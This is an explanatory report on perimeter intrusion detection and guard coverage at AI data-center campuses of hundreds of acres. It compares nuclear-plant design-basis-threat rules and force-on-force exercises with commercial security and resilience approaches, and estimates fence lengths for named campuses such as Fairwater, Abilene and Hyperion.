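# Perimeter intrusion detection and guard coverage at AI campuses of hundreds of acres

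## What protects a long perimeter, and how large an AI campus is

Perimeter intrusion detection uses sensors along a site's boundary to alert guards when someone crosses it. Nuclear plants, prisons and military bases have relied on it for decades. AI campuses, the groups of data-center buildings in which companies train and run large AI models, now need it over much greater lengths than an ordinary data center does. Goldman and Rapp (2026), in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center*, describe the older type of data center as a single building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet. The outer walls of a square, single-storey building that size measure less than 700 m in total. The new campuses cover hundreds or thousands of acres, and a fence around one would be about 4.5 km to more than 14 km long.

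A physical protection system combines sensors, barriers, people and procedures to detect, delay and stop an intruder. Most of the theory comes from nuclear security, much of it from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that was publishing design methods for nuclear sites in the 1970s. The data-center industry has less theory of its own. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, recalls that many operators treated fences, guards and cameras as a mature function, important but not always strategic. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) are a foundation for more detailed best practices, which the association's data-center board has yet to write.

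### Detection, assessment, delay and response

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a Sandia guide for plant designers, places everything a protection system does on one timeline. The intruder needs time to cross the boundary and the open ground behind it, get through doors, and carry out the theft or damage. The defenders' time starts after the intruder's, at the first alarm (T0). An operator then judges whether the alarm is real, usually from a camera picture, and decides at TA. Responders must hear where to go and travel there, and TI is the moment when enough of them have arrived to stop the intruder. They interrupt the attack only if TI comes before TC, the moment the intruder completes the task.

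Guards do not know that they have an intruder until somebody has assessed the alarm, meaning judged what caused it. Animals, wind and rain all set off outdoor sensors, and engineers call an alarm with a real but harmless cause a nuisance alarm. Whitehead and colleagues state that "detection without assessment is not considered detection". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handbook on physical protection likewise defines detection as beginning when a sensor or a person notices something and ending when an assessment has established the cause. A high probability of detection, meaning the chance that a sensor raises an alarm when a real intruder crosses it, is therefore worth little if the control room cannot tell intrusions from nuisance alarms.

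Delay is the time an intruder needs after detection to get past barriers, cover the distance and complete the task. Time spent before the first alarm does not count, because the response has not yet begun. In a hypothetical intrusion, the intruder needs twelve minutes from the fence to the end of the task, and responders need six minutes from the alarm. If a sensor at the fence raises the alarm after one minute, eleven minutes remain and the responders arrive five minutes before the intruder finishes. If the fence has no sensor and the first alarm comes from a building door after nine minutes, three minutes remain and the responders arrive three minutes too late. The barriers and guards are the same in both cases, but only the first has timely detection, which means detection early enough that the remaining delay is longer than the response time.

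An alarm therefore does not prevent damage if nobody can respond in time, although it may produce a good recording and later an arrest. If responders are twenty minutes away and the intruder needs ten to finish, better sensors will not solve the problem; the site needs more delay near the target or closer responders. Responders must also be able to win the confrontation once they arrive, so analysts estimate the probability of interruption and the probability of neutralization separately.

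A visible fence and visible guards may also deter intruders. Both Sandia and the IAEA accept that deterrence exists, but Whitehead and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it is nearly impossible to measure. The IAEA also warns that an absence of attacks does not prove that the protection deterred them, since nobody may have been interested in attacking.

### Theft and sabotage

A saboteur only has to reach the target, while a thief must also take something and get out with it. For this reason, Whitehead and colleagues treat sabotage as the harder case at a power plant, and their whole manual focuses on preventing it.

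Theft and sabotage call for different protection. A thief also has to get out, which gives guards more time after the alarm. Guards who arrive too late to stop the break-in may still close the gates, and exit searches also help. None of this helps against sabotage, where responders must get between the intruder and the equipment before the intruder reaches it. The alarm must therefore come early, and the barriers must stand where they delay the intruder most. Where targets for theft and sabotage share an area, the IAEA asks for the stricter of the two sets of requirements.

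A thief has to carry cable, tools or chips off an AI campus, but a spy may be able to copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, over a network from another continent. A single AI chip costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to Goldman and Rapp. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), therefore applies different US government construction rules for secure rooms depending on whether the operator is mainly worried about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection for AI systems against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

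Designers of nuclear plants have settled which loss from sabotage they must prevent, but designers of AI campuses mostly have not. Protecting everything is neither possible nor practical, as Whitehead and colleagues put it, so a nuclear designer works back from a release of radiation to the combinations of equipment whose loss would cause it. At an AI campus, the direct loss is computing time and costly equipment. Security Today's *Modern AI Campuses Need Layered Perimeter Security Systems* cites Uptime Institute research finding that over half of major data-center disruptions cost more than $100,000 and one in five cost more than $1 million. These figures cover data centers in general and are a poor guide to what a deliberate attack on a campus worth tens of billions of dollars would cost.

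### Fence length and distance

A square site of area A needs a fence of length 4√A. An acre is about 4,047 square metres, so a square site of 400 acres has sides of 1.27 km and a fence of 5.1 km, while 1,000 acres need about 8 km of fence. Because fence length grows with the square root of area, a site with four times the land needs only twice the fence. The fence needed per acre therefore falls from nearly 13 m at 400 acres to 8 m at 1,000 acres and 4.5 m at 3,200 acres.

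Responders have farther to travel on a larger campus. A guard post at the centre of a 400-acre square is 0.9 km from the corners in a straight line, and at 3,200 acres the distance is 2.5 km. The distance by road is longer. The area that responders may have to search for an intruder who has crossed the fence grows in proportion to the area of the campus.

Real plots also need more fence than a square of the same area. A rectangle four times as long as it is wide needs 25% more, or about 10 km for 1,000 acres, and separate parcels need even more. *Mount Pleasant*, a set of research notes on Microsoft's land in Wisconsin, lists parcels of 214, 115 and 791 acres. One square of that total area would need 8.5 km of fence, while three separate squares would need 13.6 km. But an owner may fence only the developed part, so an estimate from acreage can be too high or too low.

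Published areas still give a fair idea of the scale. Fairwater in Wisconsin, the smallest of the four campuses in the table below, covers 315 acres, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. Bloomberg News (2025) found in city documents that about 875 acres were set aside in Abilene, Texas, for the first campus of Stargate, the data-center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic on 1,200 acres of former farmland at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Weise and Metz's *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will eventually cover more than 3,200 acres, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

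| Campus | Published area (acres) | Fence if square (km) | Centre to corner (km) | Source for the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | 315 | 4.5 | 0.8 | Microsoft |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | about 875 | 7.5 | 1.3 | Bloomberg News |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,200 | 8.8 | 1.6 | Weise and Metz |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (planned) | more than 3,200 | 14.4 | 2.5 | WRKF |

Published areas sometimes differ. For Abilene, Baxtel's *Lancium*, a directory entry named after the landowner, gives 800 acres, and CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas* gives 1,100. For a given shape, perimeter grows with the square root of area, so although the higher figure is more than a third larger, the fence only lengthens from 7.2 to 8.4 km. Campuses also grow. Hyperion began with 2,250 acres, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had bought roughly 1,400 more next door. These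 sites are not exceptional, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists another campus of 1,200 acres under construction in Shackelford County, Texas.

### What stands inside the fence

The core of a campus is its data halls, which hold the chips, but buildings take up little of the land. Fairwater has three large buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof, or about 28 acres, which is less than a tenth of the site. Hyperion will have nearly 10 million square feet, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Even if every hall has a single floor, that is about 230 acres, also less than a tenth of the site.

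Much of the rest is used for power and cooling. Chips at this density produce more heat than ordinary air cooling can remove, so chillers, pipes and banks of fans stand outside the halls. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across. Substations lower the grid's high voltage to a level the campus can use. Generators stand by in case the grid fails, and some campuses have complete power plants. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will burn natural gas on the premises, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Service roads, car parks and open ground fill the space between.

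The Abilene campus has eight data halls with chillers, substations and a gas plant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion. Few people work there relative to its value. Goldman and Rapp quote a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs for a typical data center. An intruder on a large campus may therefore cross a lot of ground before meeting anyone, so most detection must come from sensors.

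Construction affects perimeter security for years at a time. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus has 18 operational buildings and will add 14 more by 2028. At Hyperion, officials expect up to 7,500 construction workers and do not expect the full build-out before 2036. A security plan for a growing campus has to allow for a moving boundary and for a very large number of people with a legitimate reason to be inside it.

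### The ladder of attackers

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the strongest attack a site must be able to defeat. It specifies the number of attackers and their weapons, skills and inside help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supplies the DBT for US nuclear plants, and designers then test their protection against it.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015) draws possible attackers as a spectrum from protesters to nation states. The site answers for everything up to the DBT. What lies beyond it is a risk that someone has accepted or a matter for the state. For an AI campus it is useful to divide the spectrum into six rungs:

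1. Trespassers and thieves, who are curious or want goods they can sell, and who have little reason to stay once someone has seen them.
2. Protesters, who want attention and may block a gate or enter the grounds.
3. Lone violent attackers, who are ready to destroy equipment or hurt people but have only their own means.
4. Small armed teams, who plan together and divide the work. Sandia's 2015 training example of a DBT belongs here, with eight attackers and one or two insiders.
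5. State operatives, who have a government's money, training and patience. Thiergart and colleagues assume operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on up to $1 billion, although much of that effort would go into computers and supply chains.
6. Military strikes, which come by air and against which a fence is irrelevant.

Insiders are not a separate attacker level, because an employee or contractor may help an attacker at almost any level or act alone. A badge holder who comes in through the gate does not set off the fence sensors.

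The level of threat a site is designed to withstand matters more than any choice of equipment, but choosing that level is uncertain. Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) faced the same problem because nuclear sites had suffered few attacks to learn from. Its approach was to study robberies, bombings and terrorist assaults elsewhere, and to test each design against a range of threats to show the owner at what level protection began to fail. AI campuses are in a similar position today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that physical attack becomes a more important concern once an operator considers capable states, which few commercial sites have had to do.

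### Three positions

Advocates of nuclear-style protection want AI campuses to have a design basis threat (DBT), sensors around the whole boundary, and an on-site armed force that can defeat the attacker the DBT describes. Advocates of ordinary commercial security would use radar, cameras and a modest guard force to find and identify intruders, and would leave anyone dangerous to the police. Critics of relying on the outer fence would treat it as an early layer at most and spend the money on hardened buildings and rooms around the critical assets. Thiergart and colleagues similarly list perimeter fencing as one of several layers a site may include.

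## The case for nuclear-style protection

The owner of an AI campus has reason to spend about as much on security as an attack would cost the owner. If an attack would also seriously harm the country, for instance because government agencies and the armed forces depend on the computing, the owner will spend too little. Advocates of nuclear-style protection conclude that a public authority should write the site's design basis threat (DBT) and require the owner to defend against it. They want armed guards on site because a force that has to travel may arrive too late. They also want regular staged attacks, because an untested plan may fail for reasons nobody foresaw.

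These demands depend on one another, because an operator needs a design basis threat (DBT) to decide how many guards are enough and how hard a test should be, and needs tests to find out whether the guards could defeat the attack the DBT describes. US nuclear power plants meet all of these demands as commercial businesses with private guards, so the model does not require soldiers or state ownership.

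### Support for the model at AI sites

Writers on AI security have mostly taken up parts of this model. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of how to defend US AI infrastructure, includes the premise about national harm. It treats uninterrupted access to computing power as a national security priority because federal agencies are building AI into their decisions and an interruption could put vital national functions at risk. This is a good reason for strong protection of some kind. It is a weaker reason for a campus whose work other campuses could take over, and it does not settle whether the protection should include an armed force.

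*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for a larger government role. IAPS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a security standard for AI data centers with the defense and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and industry. A standard would give owners a common target, but NIST does not license sites or send mock attackers to test them.

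The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further in describing the attacker, which is the first thing a DBT has to do. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) also addresses a nation-state attacker but does not start by describing one. It contrasts strategy, which starts from the losses a site must prevent and uses them to guide the design, with tactics, which start from the threat and assess an existing design. A DBT alone is a threat-first approach. Nuclear designers combine the two approaches by also working back from a release of radiation.

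### Where the nuclear DBT came from

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear plants, decided that owners did not have to protect them against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept that limit when it wrote the first nuclear DBT in the late 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

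The attacks of September 11, 2001 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider how large a threat a plant's guards should be able to handle. In April 2003 it ordered a stronger design basis threat (DBT), which it described as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face under existing law. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the NRC to formally revise the DBT and to consider twelve factors, including large explosives, modern weapons and attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant.

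The revised rule took effect in April 2007. It assumes attackers who are willing to kill and to die and who know which targets they want. They may work in one team or several, enter from more than one point, and have help from an insider. The rule also covers a wider range of land vehicles than before, attacks by water, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault from outside. The rule is public, but the number of attackers, their weapons and their ammunition are in classified documents, which the NRC calls adversary characteristics documents.

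There are two nuclear DBTs. Power reactors must protect against radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could expose the public to radiation. Two fuel facilities, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, hold material that could be used in weapons and must also protect against its theft. An AI campus would need the same distinction between sabotage and theft.

### What a plant has to do

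Section 73.1 of the federal nuclear regulations sets out the design basis threat (DBT), and section 73.55 sets out how a power reactor must protect against it. The core duty is to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats up to and including the DBT. Interdiction here is close to what Sandia's analysts call interruption. The owner writes security, training and contingency plans, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the plant against them.

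Section 73.55 also sets many specific requirements, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rules, describes those that now apply. Plants must keep isolation zones, which are clear strips beside a barrier where an intruder is easier to see, and light the site to at least 0.2 foot-candles (about 2 lux). They must search people, vehicles and materials, have at least ten armed responders, and review the whole security program every 24 months. Related sections cover cybersecurity and background checks on people who may enter without an escort.

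A nuclear plant is laid out in three zones. The outermost is the owner-controlled area, a buffer of land that belongs to the plant. The protected area is inside that buffer, and only some employees and monitored visitors may enter it. The plant must detect anyone trying to break into this area. The vital area is inside the protected area, behind more barriers and stricter access rules, and holds the equipment whose loss could cause a radiation release.

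Under the nuclear rules, the strictest duties begin at the edge of the protected area rather than at the edge of the property. An owner who copied this layout on a thousand-acre campus would not have to put a full set of sensors on every kilometre of the outer boundary, and advocates who want them there are asking for more than those rules require. Whether nuclear methods fit an AI campus at all depends partly on where its inner boundary should run.

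Within the vital area, planners base protection on target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. Destroying one pump achieves little if another does the same work, so attackers have to disable a whole set, and the guards succeed if they prevent that. Target sets let a plant concentrate its guards and barriers on a few places and give the tests a clear measure of failure.

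### Force-on-force exercises

In a force-on-force exercise, a trained mock adversary attacks the plant and the guards try to stop it. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. It visited each plant once every eight years before the 2001 attacks and once every three years afterwards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Congress made the three-year interval a legal requirement in 2005.

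The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked through the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command then helped them write scenarios to test possible weaknesses in the defense. During the exercise, the mock adversary tried to reach a target set and simulate its destruction, using electronic equipment in place of live weapons. The plant kept its normal guard force on duty and used a second force for the exercise.

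Inspectors recorded one of four outcomes for each exercise. It was effective if the guards carried out their protective strategy as the approved plans required, and ineffective if they did not show that they could. It was marginal if the guards stopped the attackers after the simulated loss of part of the target set but before the loss of all of it. It was indeterminate if something abnormal, such as a serious failure in the control of the exercise, distorted the result. The table compares 2025 with 2024. The 2024 figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

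| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 34 | 30 |
| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 0 | 2 |
| Exercises held | 38 | 33 |

Guards were effective in 64 of the 71 exercises, or 90%. Inspectors recorded eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, and never more than two in a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that one mock attack in 2012 ended with a complete target set destroyed or damaged in the simulation.

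These results are the best public evidence that a private guard force can usually defeat a defined attacker, and ordinary commercial sites have nothing comparable. They are still weaker evidence about a real attack than the percentage suggests, because the guards know they are in an exercise, and simulated weapons and pauses can distort the outcome. A good national record also does not guarantee a good defense at a given site. In 2012, for example, three peace activists broke into Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

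Each plant also undergoes few exercises. If a plant's guards would lose to one attack in ten, a single exercise would reveal the problem 10% of the time and two independent exercises would reveal it 19% of the time, so most such plants would pass. The exercises are more useful for finding specific mistakes that a plant can correct than for measuring its probability of neutralization.

The NRC has nevertheless halved the number of exercises it runs at each plant. Until the end of 2025 it ran two every three years. Since January 2026 it has run one and observed another run by the plant's owner. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff asked to return to running two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners declined the request in April.

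They did accept two other changes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Owners may now play a larger part in writing the scenarios, and inspectors will describe outcomes in terms of lessons and corrections. In a bigger change, the NRC will stop running exercises at power plants after the current cycle ends in 2028 and will instead observe a single exercise that the owner runs. Its staff must present a transition plan by June 2028.

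### What the DBT leaves to the state

The 1967 rule, which is still in force, frees owners from designing against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Read literally, "other person" could cover almost any terrorist. The NRC reads the rule more narrowly, saying its main purpose was to spare private owners from defending against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The DBT can therefore include a determined terrorist team, while the armed forces remain responsible for defending against a foreign army.

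Attacks from the air are also outside the DBT. Critics found this hard to accept after the 2001 attacks, which used airliners. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to require barriers of steel beams and cables around plants. The NRC refused, arguing that plants already had to limit the effects of a crash and that other federal bodies, including the military, were responsible for actively defending against aircraft.

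Plants still have to prepare for some attacks that their guards cannot stop. Since 2002 the NRC has required plans for large fires and explosions, so that operators can keep cooling the core and the spent fuel. In 2009 it required designers of new reactors to show that a crash by a large airliner would not cause a radioactive release. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC now wants to drop the 2009 rule because it concluded that the extra safety at future reactors would not justify the cost.

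A bill in Congress would shift part of the defense against drones from the government to private owners. Senator Tom Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers could be covered if the Department of Homeland Security designated them as high-risk sites. Owners of designated sites could use nets, guns or directed-energy systems against a credible threat. This would go beyond the traditional arrangement for nuclear sites, in which the government deals with threats from the air.

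A campus that faithfully copied the nuclear model would prepare for a small armed team and leave a foreign military to the government. That division matters a great deal for AI campuses because the SL5 draft treats foreign states as the most worrying attackers. The model would also do little against state operatives who work through computers and supply chains instead of sending an armed team. Nuclear experience therefore supports using guards against armed sabotage much better than it supports a claim that guards would make a campus safe from states.

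### The rules under revision

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The NRC published its proposal on June 26, 2026. Plants would still have to defend against the design basis threat, but would have much more freedom in how to do so. The table compares the main duties in section 73.55 and its appendices with the proposed changes.

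| Subject | Rule in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the site's own strategy needs |
| Reliance on outside forces | Plant needs its own armed responders | Partial reliance allowed; total reliance only with Commission approval |
| Harm to prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | Release of radiation above set dose values |
| Isolation zones | Required | Voluntary, described in guidance |
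| Lighting | Fixed minimum level | Any technology that allows detection and assessment at all times |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Review of the security program | Every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |

The NRC justifies the changes to isolation zones and lighting by saying that newer sensors can outperform a person looking across a dimly lit strip. If the sensors work that well in practice, the changes would save considerable land and equipment on a long perimeter.

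The proposal would also link protection more closely to consequences. An owner could analyse whether attackers within the DBT could cause a release above the dose values. If the plant's design made this impossible without help from guards, alarms or operators, the owner would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55. Owners of spent fuel stores separate from a working reactor could also drop protection against the DBT, because an attack there would do less harm.

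The same reasoning supports strict rules for an AI campus whose loss would cripple services the country needs. It also implies that an owner who spreads the computing over several sites, so that losing any one does little harm, should not have to keep a large armed guard force at each.

The NRC extended the proposal's original comment deadline of July 27. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a separate rule on reactor licensing, completed at the end of October, was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations to become final under the executive order. The security proposal was therefore still pending, and the existing duties, including the minimum of ten armed responders, still applied. The changes to inspections and exercises are further along, because the commissioners approved them in April. The new inspections will need about half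 the previous resources, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

Edwin Lyman, who directs work on nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, believes the proposal is meant to save owners money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argues that local police have other priorities, may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. The requirement for Commission approval makes plants less likely to dismiss their guards, but it does not address his concern about police training. Lyman does welcome one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain more highly enriched fuels.

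According to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The NRC estimates the savings from changing them at $45 million to $52 million a year, which is modest for a whole industry. Anyone who wants to use nuclear plants as the model for AI campuses now has to specify which version of the rules they mean, because the NRC itself considers some of the familiar requirements unnecessary.

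### Objections to the DBT as a method

The most basic objection is to the phrase "largest reasonable threat," which defines the attacker partly by what a private guard force can be expected to defeat. The strength of real attackers does not depend on an owner's budget. Critics told Congress that the nuclear DBT left out major types of weapons and did not reflect the strongest credible threat known to the intelligence agencies. In January 2009 NRC staff proposed adding to the attackers' assumed capabilities, and the commissioners rejected the idea in a 2–2 vote, according to news reports. The Department of Energy, which sets its own threat level for nuclear weapons sites, raised it after 2001 and adopted a less demanding policy in 2008, after complaints about cost.

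The reply is that every DBT has to stop somewhere, and that plants have emergency plans with local, state and federal forces for attacks too strong for their guards. This division of labour is reasonable if the outside forces can arrive in time and the government has knowingly accepted the remaining risk. The objection is strongest where nobody has knowingly accepted that risk. A company that wrote its own DBT for an AI campus could choose an attacker it could afford to defeat, and the government might never learn that it had been left to deal with stronger ones.

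The cost of a defense also affects how it is tested. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff plan to adopt a scoring method that limits how many features of the design basis threat (DBT) a single scenario may use. Industry is developing the method, which is modelled on one at the Department of Energy. The NRC says the limit will keep scenarios hard but reasonable for a private force, though it concedes people may conclude that the exercises no longer test the full DBT. The limit can make an individual exercise more realistic, since real attackers rarely have every advantage at once. But guards who pass have shown only that they can defeat some combinations of the DBT's features, not necessarily the most demanding ones.

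Secrecy is another problem, because outsiders cannot judge whether the DBT is strong enough without knowing the number of attackers and their weapons. They also cannot see what went wrong in a failed exercise. The NRC answers, correctly, that publishing such details would help attackers, and adds that members of Congress receive a classified report. Until now the public has at least been able to count the failed exercises. That will end under the new system, because inspectors will no longer label exercises effective or ineffective and the annual report will have to change.

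Regular testing may also lead a site to prepare for the test. Guards can become very good at stopping the kinds of attack that examiners tend to stage, and owners benefit from results that look good. Lyman makes a stronger version of this criticism about the 2026 changes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). Lyman compares exercises run by plant managers to professional wrestling and argues that they create a conflict of interest, which the law requires the NRC to mitigate.

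Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that owners would add realism because they know their plants best. He also expects both sides to learn more once nobody is trying to win. NRC staff listed some of the risks: scenarios may vary in quality between plants, and owners may seem less accountable if a poor result no longer counts as a violation. Groom's assurance about the target fits the present cycle, in which the NRC still approves each scenario. The NRC's control after 2028, when owners will run the exercises, depends on a plan its staff have yet to deliver.

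## The case for ordinary commercial security backed by the police

Many data-center operators and their consultants plan for likely intruders rather than the strongest possible attacker. In Sheprak's *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers*, Brian Higgins, a former police chief in New Jersey, lists trespassers, activists, copper thieves, vandals, drivers who hit fences or gatehouses, protesters, and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Most of the outsiders on this list belong on the two lowest rungs of the ladder of attackers and do not intend to fight.

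A copper thief may give up when faced with a floodlight, a voice over a loudspeaker or one guard in a vehicle, and if the thief gets away, the police can follow up using the recording. Against such intruders, the site still needs good detection and assessment, but it does not need a force that can win a gunfight. Compass Datacenters' *Taking a proactive approach to data center physical security* describes how the company judges each measure by whether it deters, detects or delays a threat, and does not include defeating the intruder as a test.

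In Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026), John Bekisz of the consultancy Guidepost Solutions also says that break-ins at data centers have been exceptions and did no real harm. He adds that they stayed out of the news to avoid raising alarm. Bekisz works directly with operators and probably knows of cases that the public does not, but nobody else can check his claim because the cases were kept quiet. He discusses insiders with clients more often than any other problem, and more guards along the fence would do little to stop them.

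The police deal with anyone too dangerous for the site's own guards. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a Security Industry Association white paper, recommends that operators agree in advance how officers will enter, make sure that both sides' radios work together, and hold joint exercises. Bekisz similarly advises that operators can install equipment to detect drones and then call the emergency services. Both plans depend on how quickly help arrives.

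### Recovery instead of more guards

If an owner puts the chance of a serious attack at 1 in 500 each year and the resulting loss at $300 million, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. A $5 million-a-year armed force would cost more than eight times what it saved, even if it stopped every attack.

Backups and spare capacity also reduce losses from fires, floods, power cuts and equipment failures. Kleyman recalls the March 2021 fire that destroyed a building at the Strasbourg site of OVH, a French cloud company. Armed guards don't help against such a fire, but a copy of the data in another city is as useful after a fire as after an attack.

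*Data Center Security* (2026), by the risk consultancy Kroll, argues that the focus of physical security has moved from guards, gates and cameras to resilience and coordinated response. Kroll would judge a security system by whether it shortened response times and reduced disruption, not by the number of cameras or guard hours. Kroll sells advice on resilience, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it concedes that the approach is weakened by a lack of practice, since companies usually have crisis plans but seldom rehearse them enough.

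Cloud companies already rely on being able to recover from failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Data Center Controls* that it gives its core applications enough spare capacity for the remaining sites to carry the load if one data center fails. Automated systems then move the traffic. Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* says the company splits data into pieces and stores copies on many computers in different places. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) credits backup power, among other things, for uptime above 99.9999%, or less than about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Equinix, which rents space to other companies, warns that customers benefit from its two power supplies only if they design their own systems to use both.

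Spare capacity is much more expensive for an AI campus. A company with ten similar data centers can add a spare for about a tenth of their combined cost, but a company that needs a whole campus for one training run would have to build a second campus, which can cost tens of billions of dollars. Training software regularly saves its progress, so an interruption doesn't have to destroy months of work, but the company still needs enough free chips elsewhere to continue.

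Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that even a slight disruption at an AI data center can have long-term consequences for training, and that companies have had few real opportunities to practise switching to another site. Damaged equipment may also be slow to replace. Kleyman cites a survey by AFCOM, a data-center trade association, in which 66% of respondents had continuing supply-chain problems and 15% reported outages caused by supply delays.

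The argument for recovery is strong for online services that already run at several sites and weaker for a campus with no substitute. It does not apply to secrets such as model weights, because a backup does not take the stolen copy away from the thief.

### What large operators do at the boundary

Microsoft, Google and AWS publish general descriptions of their physical security. Microsoft describes one set of measures for all its data centers, while AWS's *Perimeter Layer* says the measures depend on location.

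| Operator | Fence and vehicle barriers | Entry | Guards and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tall steel and concrete fences around the whole perimeter; bollards; exterior lighting | A defined access point; gates with cameras | Patrols; control room staffed day and night |
| Google | Anti-climb fence; vehicle crash barrier | Checkpoints, badges and iris scans for the buildings | Patrols day and night; overlapping thermal cameras; security operations center |
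| AWS | Fencing, depending on location | Gates staffed by security officers, whom supervisors watch by camera | Video and intrusion detection; security operations centers around the world |

Control room staff assess alarms and direct the guards. At a Microsoft data center, a door alarm brings up live video, and the supervisor watches nearby cameras and tells the responding officer what is happening. After each security event, staff write a report, look for the cause and record what they should change. Staff at AWS's operations centers assess alarms and support the guards on site, sometimes from far away. They can view images remotely, but someone near the fence still has to respond in person.

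The three companies' descriptions omit the number of guards, whether they are armed, what the police have agreed to do, response times, and the probability of detection. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from estimating the probability of interruption or telling whether a new AI campus is better protected than an older data center. Microsoft still describes its data centers as "nondescript buildings", a poor description of a 315-acre campus that the company itself has publicised.

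Operators want fewer guards at fixed posts. Dunton describes this as a main reason for buying new security technology, with cameras, other sensors, intercoms and robots taking over routine watching, remote staff handling the alarms, and guards having more time for other work. The potential savings are large on a perimeter of many kilometres. The change can maintain or improve detection while leaving fewer people close enough to respond, so an operator should measure detection and response separately.

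Rapid construction makes all of this harder. Dunton reports that companies open one building while crews are still working next to it, and that some perimeter systems are not ready when the data center starts operating. Owners then rely on temporary measures. Dunton advises them to separate live areas clearly from construction areas, control access to each, and provide temporary camera coverage.

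### Who decides how much protection is enough

In the United States, data center owners mostly decide for themselves how to secure their sites. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements specifically for data centers. That November, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) still urged policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure.

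Customers can use their contracts to require particular safeguards or a certificate from an outside auditor, and an operator that fails an audit may lose business. AWS's *Data Layer* says that external auditors check the company against more than 2,600 requirements over the year. They may interview employees, watch camera feeds and examine the devices that control access. These audits provide useful evidence that the safeguards exist and that staff follow the rules, but they don't show how the guards would perform against an armed team, which a force-on-force exercise is meant to test.

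Insurers can also make security measures a condition of cover or charge less for a well-protected site. Their policies are private, so the public cannot readily see how much the terms affect the fence or the guard force.

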